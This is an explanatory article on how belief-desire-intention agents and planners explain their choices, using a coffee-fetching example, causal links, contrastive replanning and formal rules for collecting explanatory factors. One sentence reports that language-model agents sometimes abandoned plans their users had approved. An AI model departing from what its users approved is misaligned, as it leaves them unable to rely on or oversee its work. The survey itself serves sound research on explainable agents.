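# How BDI agents explain their decisions to people

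## Agents that act from beliefs, desires and intentions

A BDI agent is a computer program that chooses its actions from explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a statement about the world or itself that the agent treats as true, though it may be wrong. A desire is a state the agent may try to bring about, and it is called a goal while the agent is pursuing it. An intention is a course of action the agent has committed to. All of these are ordinary data. An agent that "believes" it has money has an entry such as `haveMoney` in a database, and the architecture doesn't require anyone to assume that the agent has a mind.

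The ideas behind BDI agents go back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who wrote in the 1980s about the role of intentions in human planning, and to computer scientists such as Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who gave them a form that programmers could use. BDI agents have since made high-level decisions for robots and played people in training games. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, describe several that fight a fire aboard a navy ship. Part of the appeal of BDI agents is that the reasons for their decisions should already be in memory. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, observe that researchers often cite the ability to explain "in principle" as a reason for using such agents, but that few had produced explanations for end users.

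### One turn of the reasoning cycle

Most BDI agents do not invent their plans as they go. A programmer writes the plans in advance and stores them in a plan library. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable) and a body (the steps). Here is one in AgentSpeak, the language Rao developed for BDI agents:

```
+!getCoffee : haveMoney <- goto(shop); pay(shop); getCoffee(shop).
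```

This plan means that when the agent acquires the goal of getting coffee and believes it has money, it should go to the shop, pay, and take the coffee. The plus sign marks something newly added, the exclamation mark shows that the new thing is a goal to achieve, the colon introduces the context condition, and the arrow introduces the body. A change in belief can also trigger a plan, such as when the agent comes to believe that Ann is in her office or stops believing it. In the syntax that Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues set out in *AgentSpeaX*, a step in the body may perform an action, test a belief, change a belief or post a further goal.

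Now suppose the library holds three plans for that same goal, one using the kitchen machine, one using the machine in Ann's office and one using the shop. Someone asks for coffee, and the new goal arrives as an event. The interpreter, which is the software that runs the plans, collects every plan whose trigger matches. These are the relevant plans, and here there are three. It then compares each context condition with the agent's current beliefs. If the agent has no belief that Ann is in, the office plan drops out, which leaves the kitchen and the shop as the applicable plans. The interpreter selects one, say the shop, and its body becomes an intention. It runs the first step, `goto(shop)`, and the cycle starts over with fresh percepts, perhaps new events, and another step of some intention. (AgentSpeak proper has no mechanism for updating beliefs from perception. Jason, a well-known interpreter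 for the language, supplies one, as *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) explains.)

*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) describes an AgentSpeak interpreter with three selection functions, which pick the event to handle, the applicable plan to adopt and the intention to advance. The programmer defines all three. Other languages provide defaults. In Gwendolen, the BDI language that Koeman and colleagues worked with, the interpreter takes the first applicable plan listed in the program unless the programmer replaces that function. So if someone asks such an agent why it chose the kitchen over the shop, the true answer may be only that the kitchen plan came first in the file.

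When a step in a plan is itself a goal, the agent has to find a plan for that step too. The kitchen plan includes getting a staff card, and the agent chooses between its own card and a colleague's only when it reaches that step, using the beliefs it holds then. An agent can also interleave its intentions, for example by alternating between walking to the shop and dealing with a message. The reasons for a single action may therefore date from different times, and the agent may no longer hold the belief behind an early choice when someone asks about it.

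### The goal-plan tree, and a search for coffee

A heap of separate plans is hard to reason about, so much of the work on explanation redraws the library as a goal-plan tree, which breaks a goal into the subgoals and actions that achieve it. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, defines a goal tree *GT* like this:

```
GT    ::= (ActionName, Pre, Post) | (GoalName, Type, Child+)
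Child ::= (Cond, GT)
Type  ::= all | seq | one | sone | xone
```

So a tree is either an action or a goal. An action has a pre-condition, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and a post-condition, which holds afterwards. A goal has a type and at least one child, and each child is a smaller tree with a condition attached. The type fixes what the agent does with the children:

- *all*: it does every child, in any order.
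- *seq*: it does every child, in the listed order.
- *one*: it picks one child whose condition holds.
- *sone*, or ordered one: it goes down the list and takes the first child whose condition holds.
- *xone*, or exclusive one: it picks one child, and the designer has declared that no two of the conditions can hold at once.

An exclusive *one* node executes just like a plain *one* node. Declaring it exclusive helps with explanation because, if the conditions exclude each other, knowing that one held is enough to know that the others failed. Similarly, if an agent chooses the third child of an ordered *one* node, the first two must have been unavailable. Only at a plain *one* node can the agent have several usable options and a reason to prefer one of them.

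The tree structure corresponds closely to AgentSpeak. Plans with the same trigger form a node where the agent carries out one child, and the body of each plan forms a *seq* node below it. A traditional BDI tree therefore alternates between these two kinds of node.

The standard example comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*. Jo is an academic visiting another university, and he needs coffee. A software agent in Jo's position would have this tree, with each option's condition written before it:

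```
getCoffee (one)
|-- staffCardAvailable : getKitchenCoffee (seq)
|     |-- getStaffCard (one)
|     |     |-- ownCard : getOwnCard
|     |     |-- colleagueAvailable : getOthersCard
|     |-- goto(kitchen)
|     |-- getCoffee(kitchen)
|-- AnnInOffice : getOfficeCoffee (seq)
|     |-- goto(office)
|     |-- getPod
|     |-- getCoffee(office)
|-- haveMoney : getShopCoffee (seq)
      |-- goto(shop)
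      |-- pay(shop)
      |-- getCoffee(shop)
```

The kitchen machine is free but makes poor coffee and needs a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's pod machine makes good coffee and is also free, but Ann has to be in her office. The shop sells the best coffee. Jo cares about quality first, then money, then distance, so Winikoff and colleagues tag each option with its quality, cost and distance. The agent uses these tags to rank whichever options are available. The kitchen's coffee always ranks last, while the choice between Ann's office and the shop depends on circumstances such as how much money Jo has and where he is.

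Pre- and post-conditions link the steps of a branch. Taking one's own card has the post-condition `haveCard`, and using the kitchen machine has the pre-condition `haveCard` and `at(kitchen)`, so both earlier steps must succeed before the last one can run. When a step fails, the failure passes up the tree. For example, if Jo goes to Ann's office and finds that Ann has left for a meeting, `getPod` fails, and so does the whole office sequence. The failure then reaches the *one* node at the top, where the agent tries another option whose condition holds, perhaps the shop.

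### Why people expect such agents to be easy to explain

The usual argument starts from how people explain one another's behaviour. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people mostly explain deliberate acts by giving reasons, which he sorts into desires, beliefs and valuings. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a boy who opens a window, either because he believed someone was outside or because he wanted to see who it was. A valuing is a liking or disliking for an action or its outcome, such as a fondness for snow. For an agent, it amounts to a preference for one available option over another. In Harbers and colleagues' summary of Malle's framework, people also explain deliberate acts by the causal history of a reason (how the person came to have that belief or goal) and by enabling factors (what made the person capable of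 the act).

People also attribute beliefs and desires to machines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances one can take towards a thing, such as a coffee machine. From the mechanical stance, a pump pushes hot water through ground beans. From the design stance, the machine is there to make coffee. From the intentional stance, it wants to see a staff card. The intentional stance is a stretch for a coffee machine but comes naturally with a robot that moves about and seems to pursue a goal. Winikoff and colleagues cite experiments in which people explained robots' behaviour by beliefs and desires, much as they would a person's. According to *Explainable Agents and Robots*, a review by Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019), a user who gets no explanation makes one up, which may not match anything inside the agent. The review warns that such misreadings can put the user's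 safety at risk.

BDI fits human explanation better for beliefs and desires than for valuings. A BDI agent stores beliefs and goals because it cannot run without them. It can run without preferences, as Gwendolen's first-in-the-file default shows, and Winikoff and colleagues had to add quality, cost and distance tags to the standard model before their agent had any valuings to report. Familiar vocabulary can also mislead, because "I preferred the shop" is easy to understand whether or not any preference entered into the choice. An explanation is faithful only if it cites the reasons that actually produced the behaviour, and a program can produce fluent explanations in terms of beliefs and desires that do not cite those reasons.

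Explaining an agent also differs from explaining a classifier, which is what most research on explainable AI has focused on. Anjomshoae and colleagues call the classifier research data-driven and the agent research goal-driven. If a neural network labels a photograph of a tomato as a dog, there is one input and one output, and a typical explanation identifies the features of the image that led to the label. An agent's action is part of a longer sequence. If someone sees the agent pick up its staff card and asks why, nothing in the scene at that moment explains it. The explanation has to mention the goal the agent adopted earlier, the news that Ann was out, and the kitchen machine the agent has not yet reached.

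### Programs that replayed their rules

Work on explanation is older than BDI agents. In the 1970s the developers of MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating infections, added a debugging command called RULE, which displayed the rule the program was applying. They then realized that displaying the rule in English instead of the programming language LISP would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* they describe how they expanded RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to move up the chain of reasoning to the topmost goal, and HOW, which let the user move back down its branches. They later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a system.

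But replayed rules were poor explanations, because MYCIN had no record of why a rule's conclusion followed from its premises. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compared such programs to a cook who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. He had watched medical students and fellows use a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. One of them asked why the program was temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was due for surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis, but a program can lower the dose without containing that fact. Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the first one from medical facts and principles, and keep a record of the derivation for answering later questions. As Harbers and colleagues report it, the general lesson by 1993, when Swartout and Johanna Moore reviewed the field, was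 that designers must include the information that explanations need, even where the program could do its job without it.

Researchers in military simulation took up the problem next, and they needed to explain an agent's conduct. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, which answers questions on behalf of a simulated fighter pilot after a mission. Debrief retrieves the situation in which the pilot made a decision, removes features of that situation one at a time, and reruns the pilot's own decision procedure after each removal. If the decision changes, the removed feature mattered. To explain why the pilot began using its weapons, Debrief needed seven reruns, two to establish that the unknown aircraft was relevant and five to find which facts about it mattered, including that it was known to be hostile. The method automatically leaves out implementation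 detail and also shows what the pilot might have done instead. Harbers and colleagues object that Debrief works out what the pilot must have believed and has no access to its actual beliefs. This objection is somewhat unfair, because Debrief saves the pilot's working memory during the mission and infers which of the saved facts affected the decision.

Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described a training game in which US Army captains each command about 120 simulated soldiers. The game logs thousands of events per mission. Afterwards the captain can replay the mission, click on a soldier and choose from a fixed menu of questions about the platoon's task, progress, organisation, numbers and ammunition. An early version also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers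 removed those explanations, partly because they exposed behaviour that did not follow Army doctrine. This is some evidence that the explanations were faithful.

The game could not explain to a captain why soldiers must secure the perimeter before they assault a building, because its task knowledge held the order of the steps but not the reason for it. Swartout's cake example shows the same problem. A *seq* node on its own also records only the order. In the coffee tree, the pre- and post-conditions supply the reason, since the agent goes to the kitchen first because it has to be there to use the machine. But core AgentSpeak has no place for such conditions, as Winikoff and colleagues acknowledge in presenting AgentSpeaX. A designer who wants the agent to explain the order of its steps has to add them, although the agent would fetch the coffee just as well without them.

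## What an agent must be able to explain: plans, choices and changes of plan

How much a designer has to add depends on what people will ask the agent. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) set out requirements that robot builders still follow. They define explainable agency as an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Their main example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission largely on its own, then summarises what it did and answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They expect this to be far harder than explaining single choices as they arise, which is all a recommender system has to do.

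They ask for four abilities:

- *Explaining decisions made in planning.* The agent states which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it selected.
- *Reporting actions.* The agent tells people what it did, in as much or as little detail as they want, and relates its actions to its goals and plans. Jo's agent should be able to answer "I got coffee from the kitchen" or go down to the staff card and the walk.
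- *Explaining departures from the plan.* The agent describes how events diverged from what it had planned and how it adapted. On request it also proposes courses of action that look better in hindsight, and describes what it would have done in other situations.
- *Using human concepts.* The agent can store its data in any form, but it has to answer in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise.

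Langley and colleagues argue that an agent needs three elements to have these abilities. The first is content that supports explanation, which includes terms for objects and actions and a notation for the choices the agent faced and the criteria it used to make them. The second is an episodic memory, which records the options the agent weighed on a particular occasion, the steps it carried out and the surprises that made it revise its plan. They compare this memory to the transcripts that psychologists collect by asking people to think aloud while they solve a problem. The third element is a way to interpret a question, find the relevant part of the memory and report it.

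A BDI agent already has part of the first element, because its beliefs, goals and plans are in a readable form, but it usually has none of the others. An ordinary interpreter lists the applicable plans, picks one and discards the list, so the agent has no record that the office plan was ruled out.

The requirements also fit BDI agents slightly awkwardly. Langley and colleagues have in mind agents that search for their own plans, and they fault Johnson's fighter pilot and van Lent's soldiers for following knowledge that people had written in advance. Most BDI agents also follow such knowledge, so for them "the alternatives it considered" can only mean the stored plans that matched. The paper is a two-page challenge without an implemented system, and Langley and colleagues knew of no work that had all four abilities.

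More recent systems try to explain why they chose one plan over others. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes a robot that compares plans, stores the comparison in an episodic memory, retrieves what is relevant to a question and uses a language model to word the answer. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) applies a similar approach to restoring power after an outage. One component logs whether each action was feasible, the reason for any failure, and how much load it restored. Another receives the candidate plans with their scores and explains why the system selected one and rejected the rest. The paper argues that the explanation reflects the decision itself rather than a story made up afterwards, because it draws on the evaluations used to decide. That is a fair claim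 about the comparison between candidates, but the explanation doesn't cover why the language models proposed those candidates, and only its instructions restrict the explaining model to the log.

### Explaining conduct by social norms

An agent can explain itself well and still behave badly, so Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, also requires it to follow norms. An agent has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, and justified agency if it also explains its activities in terms of those norms. Langley imagines a driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and at one point drives on the pavement. Asked about it afterwards, he explains himself almost entirely in terms of norms, saying that his friend's life was in danger and that this mattered more than the traffic laws he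 broke.

Langley also insists that the reasons be genuine, not plausible rationalisations made up afterwards. In his view, this rules out agents that act on opaque policies learned from large training sets.

His main hypothesis is that justified agency should need no mechanism beyond the abilities to explain the pursuit of goals and to follow norms, because a designer can encode a norm much like a goal, as a state to avoid along the way. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) puts part of this into practice by writing norms as rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always or eventually, and generating English explanations that appeal to those rules.

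The hypothesis seems most likely to hold for norms that the agent treats as absolute. Suppose Jo's agent has a rule against borrowing a colleague's staff card without asking. If the rule is absolute, it removes that option, and "I wasn't allowed to" is a complete answer. If the agent can weigh the rule against other things, it may borrow the card anyway, and then it has to explain what outweighed the rule. The hospital drive is an example of this harder case. Langley accepts that norms may need richer explanations than goals do, and proposes testing this by building the two abilities separately, merging them and checking whether the justifications are acceptable.

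### "Why fetch a card?" and "why the kitchen?"

Suppose Jo's agent fetches its own staff card, walks to the kitchen and makes coffee there. If someone asks why it fetched the card, the answer is that the kitchen machine needs one. This answer explains the plan by showing how a step contributes to the goal.

Planning researchers usually build such answers from causal links. A causal link has the form (A, e, B). As Lindner and Olz, in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, define it, action A comes before action B and has the effect e, B has e among its pre-conditions, and no action in between undoes e. If the last step of the kitchen plan has the post-condition `haveCoffee`, the plan contains these links:

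```
(getOwnCard,         haveCard,    getCoffee(kitchen))
(goto(kitchen),      at(kitchen), getCoffee(kitchen))
(getCoffee(kitchen), haveCoffee,  Goal)
```

A program can recover the causal links between steps from a finished plan. For each precondition of a step, it searches backwards through the earlier steps until it finds one that brings the condition about. It then fills in the template "The agent did A to achieve e, which enables B." In *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues combine causal relations with temporal and hierarchical ones, so an explanation can also point to the larger task a step belongs to.

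Such an explanation is most useful when an action comes long before the need it serves. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) mention a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to meet demand at the evening peak, when the network will be too heavily loaded to reconfigure.

Suppose someone then asks why the agent went to the kitchen and not to the shop. The causal links don't explain this, because they would be the same whether the agent had no money, disliked paying or had no plan for the shop at all. "Because I had a card, and the kitchen machine takes cards" is true, but it shows only that the kitchen plan works, and the shop plan may work too. To explain a choice, an agent must also say why it didn't take the other option. Either the shop was unavailable, because the agent believed it had no money, or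 it was available and the agent liked it less. Jo ranks the kitchen last, so he would go there only if his other options were unavailable. An agent that cared most about saving money might go to the kitchen even when it had money, and it would have to cite that preference to explain why.

Conversely, explaining a choice may not explain the steps taken to carry it out. "Because Ann was out and I had no money" explains why the agent chose the kitchen, but a visitor who doesn't know that the machine there takes cards still can't see why the agent went to fetch one. Winikoff similarly divides the reasons a BDI agent can give into those that show why it was able to act and those that show why it chose to.

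The wording of a question often doesn't show whether the person wants to know what an action was for or why the agent didn't do something else. Fox and colleagues point out that "why did you do that?" may be a request for a causal link when the plan is long and tangled. When the plan is short, the person can already see the link and more probably means "I would have done something else". They give the example of a rover that takes a rock sample. The answer "So that I can transmit the data later" is correct, but in a twelve-step plan it is useless because the person can already see that.

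Causal links can produce a poor explanation, or none, even for the questions they suit. Lindner and Olz describe a robot that serves the last coke from a fridge it must keep stocked, and then refills the fridge. Refilling has the pre-condition that the fridge is empty, and serving the coke emptied it. The template therefore produces the explanation that the robot served the coke in order to empty the fridge, which enabled it to refill the fridge. In another of their examples, a robot passes too close to someone and apologises. The apology has no pre-condition, so no causal link connects it to the close pass that prompted it.

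They address this by separating facts that make an action possible from facts that make it necessary, which they call demanders. A fact is a demander of an action if, had the fact been false at that moment, the agent could have skipped the action and still reached its goal with some or all of the remaining steps. For example, if the coke had still been in the fridge, the agent would not have needed to refill it. The test also gives the right answer for the apology, but it requires asking what would have happened otherwise.

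### Planning again under a constraint

An agent with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, can answer a question about a choice by trying the alternative. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) turn the user's question into a constraint φ and add it to the planning problem Π. Any plan for the restricted problem, Π × φ, is a plan for the original problem that also satisfies φ. The unchanged planner solves the restricted problem, a separate program checks the result against the original problem, and the user sees the original and new plans side by side with the differences highlighted. The user can then add another constraint and repeat the process.

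A planner in place of Jo's BDI agent would look for the coffee with the fewest points, counting one point per minute and one per dollar. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Plan | Minutes | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Shop | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The planner picks the kitchen. When a user asks "why not the shop?", the program adds the constraint that the plan must include `getCoffee(shop)` and replans. The new plan has a cost of 11, so the program answers that the shop would cost 6 points more. If the agent has no money, the restricted problem has no solution, and the program answers that the shop was impossible. Replanning therefore distinguishes the two possible reasons for a choice. The new plan can also have a lower cost than the original, which means the user's suggestion was better.

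The constraint is simple to add. To force an action into the plan, the program creates a fact that only this action can make true and adds it to the goals. To keep an action out, the program creates a fact that is true at the start and that the action would make false, then requires it to still be true at the end.

Krarup and colleagues derived their list of constraints by showing 15 people plans in three scenarios and collecting their questions. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and 151 fitted one of seven forms, such as why the plan uses one action at a certain point rather than another. The most common form, with 75 questions, was why an action is in the plan at all. Krarup and colleagues treat this as a question about the choice between doing the action and not doing it, but citing a causal link will often answer it more directly.

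Their warehouse example includes both a causal answer and a replanning answer. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, store pallets on shelves. Tom prepares shelf 1 and then drives off to shelf 2 for no visible reason. The causal answer is that he has to clear the way for Jerry, who is bringing a pallet to shelf 1. The replanning answer is that without the trip, the job would take about 23.5 minutes instead of 20. The causal answer is shorter and more informative, but only the replanning answer shows how much time the trip saves. Replanning explains much more about why Tom prepares shelf 6 when he could pick up the pallet there. If he picked it up, both robots would be carrying pallets with no shelf ready, and the job could never finish because a robot can't prepare a shelf while carrying something.

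Planners can also satisfy a constraint without serving its purpose. When a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner produces a plan in which he prepares it but never uses it. Krarup and colleagues tried requiring that the action contribute to a goal. In the resulting plan, Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picked it up again, which raised the total time to 29 minutes.

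Fox and colleagues ran into similar trouble with two simulated rovers. When they barred Rover 0 from taking the rock sample, the plan grew from 53 to 63 time units and Rover 1 did all the work. They then insisted that Rover 0 do something, and the planner sent it on a pointless drive. When they finally required it to achieve one of the goals, the planner couldn't find a plan. Replanning had shown them that the alternative was worse, but they still had to work out why from the problem description. Rover 0 can't reach the soil site, and only Rover 1 carries a camera suited to the picture, so the rock sample is the only job Rover 0 can do.

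Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, take up that gap. If Truck 2 would take longer than Truck 1, "it has to take a longer route" describes the difference, while "it is too heavy for the bridge" gives the cause. A program can look for causes by deleting details of the problem, such as the weight limit, and checking whether the two plans then cost the same. The measure is simple:

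```
convergence = 1 - (cost gap after deletion / cost gap before)
```

In the invented coffee example, making the shop's coffee free shrinks the gap from 6 points to 2. The convergence is 1 − 2/6, so the price accounts for two-thirds of the difference and the extra minutes for the rest. The 20 people in this study had to explain in their own words why a constrained plan was worse or impossible, and they also left details out in this way.

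Replanning is reasonably fast. When Krarup and colleagues put randomly generated questions to a planner on standard test problems, replanning typically took less than four seconds longer than the original planning. In 86 of 840 cases the planner found no plan before time ran out, which doesn't prove that the alternative was impossible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses this ambiguity for systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change, using a bounded search that can show that no plan exists.

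In a test of the method with 20 volunteers, the ten who saw highlighted differences and costs "somewhat agreed" on the whole that the explanations were satisfying. The ten who saw only the two plans were neutral. The reported significance is so strong that the analysis seems to have treated every rating as an independent observation, which overstates the evidence from ten people per group. Several participants still wanted the logic behind a decision, or just a one-sentence explanation.

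### What an agent with a plan library can claim

Jo's BDI agent has no planner to rerun. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) formally sets out the basic BDI rule for adopting a plan. The rule doesn't account for cost or include a search for a better plan, so the agent usually can't claim that its plan is optimal.

The quality, cost and distance tags help, but they only let the agent say that it took the best-ranked option among the plans its programmer wrote and whose conditions it believed to hold. It would not have considered a coffee van parked outside unless someone had written a plan for using one. It also chooses one node at a time, so it settles on the kitchen before deciding which card to fetch. If its own card is three floors up, the kitchen may turn out to require the most walking, even though it looked like the cheapest option. "I chose the kitchen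 because it was free" would then accurately explain the choice but be poor evidence that the choice was good.

Planners are often in a similar position, since on hard problems they tend to stop at a good plan without proving it is the best. When Krarup and colleagues added random constraints to harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans. The largest improvement reduced the plan's cost from 256 to about 171. The advantage of a planner is that a user can challenge its plan and discover that a better one exists.

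A BDI agent can run a smaller version of the same test. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) pairs a BDI agent with a separate explainer. To explain past actions, the explainer reads stored information about which events triggered which plans. To explain why the agent would not do something in future, it triggers the agent's reasoning cycle to check whether the goal is feasible. Like the reruns in Johnson's Debrief, such a test can establish that the agent would have gone to Ann's office if it had believed she was in, but it can't find a plan that isn't in the agent's library.

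### When the plan changes

Someone watches Jo's agent walk to Ann's office, turn round and go to the shop. The trip to the office contributed nothing to the coffee the agent ended up with, so causal links drawn from the steps that succeeded can't explain why the agent went there. (Lindner and Olz assume plans without superfluous actions, an assumption that fails when a run includes a failure.) Citing Ann's absence to explain the choice of the shop isn't enough either, because the agent believed she was in when it set off. A good answer has to include both the earlier plan and the surprise that changed it. The agent went to the office to get a pod, found that Ann had left, and took the best option it still had.

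Fox and colleagues divide questions about replanning into two kinds. One is "Why do I need to replan?", which an agent answers by identifying the fact its plan relied on that no longer holds. In their example, an underwater vehicle is inspecting a structure. Its software, ROSPlan, extracts from the plan every fixed fact that a later action depends on, and monitors those facts during the mission. Around 215 seconds in, the vehicle detects that there is no passage between two waypoints. An action scheduled for second 401 needed that passage. The software can therefore identify both the fact that changed and the step that will fail, about three minutes before the failure would have happened. In effect, it has found a broken causal link from the starting situation to a later action.

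Observers ask the opposite question, "why do I *not* need to replan?", when they see something odd. An unexpected current may have delayed the vehicle, in which case the agent can answer that the remaining steps have enough slack. Or nothing may have gone wrong, and the observer expected a different plan.

An agent can also change its plan because a better one has become possible. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) describes a system that works out at planning time which changes in the world would permit a better plan, then checks for them during execution. A standard BDI agent does this only if a programmer has provided for it, because the interpreter normally checks a plan's context condition only when it selects the plan. If Ann comes back while Jo's agent is on its way to the kitchen, the agent still goes there for the bad coffee, and the correct explanation is that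 nothing prompted it to reconsider.

Users of today's language-model agents often complain that an agent departed from the course they expected. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 763 such reports, 11.5 per cent of the failures that users described, including cases where an agent abandoned a plan the user had approved. Only 35 reports concerned an agent that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. A user can't easily tell from outside whether an agent is adapting sensibly or drifting aimlessly, and an explanation of the departure is one way to find out.

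When a plan fails, the agent must also explain what it chooses to do next. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) lists the options in its title: repair the old plan, make a new one, or abandon the goal and hand the problem to someone else. A new plan may also have to meet demands that the old one did not. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) distinguishes replanning from scratch, replanning with few changes, and replanning that keeps commitments other agents depend on. For example, Jo's arrangement to meet a colleague at the shop is a reason to keep the shop in the plan even if better coffee is available elsewhere.

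Such reasons can make a sound decision look like a mistake. In another invented example, a repaired plan has a cost of 9 and changes one step of the old plan, while a fresh plan has a cost of 7 and changes four. If each changed step adds a penalty of 1 because other people have to adjust to it, the totals are 10 and 11, so the agent should keep the repaired plan. Any penalty above two-thirds per step gives the same result. A user who compared only the basic costs would conclude that the agent had chosen badly, so its explanation has to mention the old plan and who was relying on it.

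## Assembling the reasons for an action

To answer "why did you do that?", a program has to turn the agent's plans and history into a list of reasons. Winikoff and colleagues published a general method for this in 2021, and Winikoff restated it more compactly in 2026. The method takes a goal-plan tree, a trace and an action X. The trace here is just the sequence of actions the agent performed. The output is a set of explanatory factors of three kinds:

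```
D: N        the agent wanted to achieve N
B: C        the agent believed C
V: M < N    the agent preferred N to M
```

If X isn't in the trace, the answer is "I didn't".

### The rules

In lightly simplified notation, the 2026 version collects these factors:

```
E(X, T) =
    { D: N          | N is an ancestor of X, and N is an "all" or "seq" node }
  ∪ { B: filter(A)  | A is X or an action before X in the trace T }
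  ∪ { B: cond(N)    | N is X or an ancestor of X }
  ∪ { B: ¬cond(M)   | M is a rejected option at a "one" node above X,
                      and its condition failed }
  ∪ { V: M < N      | M is a rejected option at a "one" node above X,
                      its condition held, and the agent took N }
```

The first line collects the goals on the path from the action up to the top of the tree. It skips every node where the agent picks one child, because the chosen child is more informative. For example, "I wanted to get office coffee" already implies "I wanted to get coffee".

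The next three lines collect beliefs. The second line takes the pre-conditions of X and of the actions that led up to it. The filter removes any pre-condition that an earlier step was certain to bring about. For example, an agent explaining why it took coffee at the shop doesn't mention being at the shop, because walking there was the first step of the plan. The filter applies only where a *seq* node fixes the order. Under an *all* node, where the order is free, the pre-condition stays in the answer even if an earlier step happened to satisfy it.

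The third line adds the conditions on the path to the action, such as having money for the shop plan. The fourth adds the conditions that failed and so ruled out other options. The last line adds valuings for the options that the agent could have taken but didn't. At a plain *one* node, each rejected option therefore adds one factor, a belief if it was unavailable or a valuing if it was available.

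These rules require both a list of actions and a record of which conditions held when the agent reached each node. The formal definition takes that record as given, but an ordinary interpreter doesn't keep one.

### "Why did you get your own card?"

Suppose the agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was away. Someone asks why it got its own card. The path from `getOwnCard` to the top of the tree runs through `getStaffCard`, `getKitchenCoffee` and `getCoffee`.

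Of those three goals, only `getKitchenCoffee` is a *seq* node, so it is the only desire. Because `getOwnCard` was the first action in the trace, the only pre-condition to include is its own, `ownCard`. The condition on the `getOwnCard` node is also `ownCard`, but the output is a set, so the belief appears once. The other condition on the path is `staffCardAvailable`, which guards the kitchen plan.

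The agent made two choices on the way down. At `getStaffCard` it could have borrowed a colleague's card, so the rejected option produces a valuing. At `getCoffee` it rejected two options. Ann's office was unavailable, which produces a belief, and the shop was available, which produces another valuing. That makes six factors:

| Factor | In English |
|---|---|
| D: getKitchenCoffee | I wanted to get coffee from the kitchen. |
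| B: ownCard | I had my own card. |
| B: staffCardAvailable | A staff card was available. |
| B: ¬AnnInOffice | Ann was not in her office. |
| V: getOthersCard < getOwnCard | I preferred getting my own card to borrowing a colleague's. |
| V: getShopCoffee < getKitchenCoffee | I preferred getting coffee from the kitchen to getting it from the shop. |

A person would probably leave out the third reason, since anyone with their own staff card has one available. The rules can't detect this redundancy because the program treats `ownCard` and `staffCardAvailable` as unrelated labels.

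More surprisingly, the six factors leave out the most obvious answer, that the kitchen machine needs a card. The 2021 version has an extra kind of factor for this, of the form "I did A in order to be able to do B later". It works much like a planner's causal link, so Winikoff and colleagues' original method would add a seventh factor connecting the card to the coffee machine. The 2026 version omits these links, so a listener has to infer what the card was for from "I wanted to get coffee from the kitchen".

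The 2021 version also has a factor for failed attempts. When the trip to Ann's office fails and the agent goes to the shop instead, it explains that it had money, preferred good coffee to bad, and had tried and failed to get pod coffee. The method excludes the failed branch from the other rules, so the agent doesn't cite conditions for the failed plan. The factor records only that the attempt failed, so someone who wants to know why it failed has to ask again.

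The two versions also differ in which earlier choices they report. If someone asks why the agent used the kitchen machine, the answer under the 2021 rules includes why it chose its own card, because those rules collect reasons from each branch where the agent had already acted. The 2026 rules use only choices directly above the action, so the answer includes the agent's belief that it had a card but not its preference for that card over a colleague's.

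### Three kinds of choice

The designer can make a choice a plain *one* node, an ordered one (*sone*) or an exclusive one (*xone*), and the explanation changes accordingly. Suppose the agent goes to the shop, the third option in the tree, and someone asks why. The answer always includes the desire for shop coffee and the belief that the agent had money. The type of the top node determines what else it contains:

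| Type of `getCoffee` | What must have happened | Added factors |
|---|---|---|
| *one* | Any option may have been available. Here, the kitchen was and Ann's office wasn't. | B: ¬AnnInOffice, V: getKitchenCoffee < getShopCoffee |
| *sone* | The kitchen and the office were both unavailable. | B: ¬staffCardAvailable, B: ¬AnnInOffice |
| *xone* | The shop was the only option available. | None |

At an ordered node, the agent cites only the options listed before the one it chose. If it had chosen the kitchen, the first option, it would have had no failed conditions to report, because it would not have needed to check the others. Neither ordered nor exclusive nodes produce valuings.

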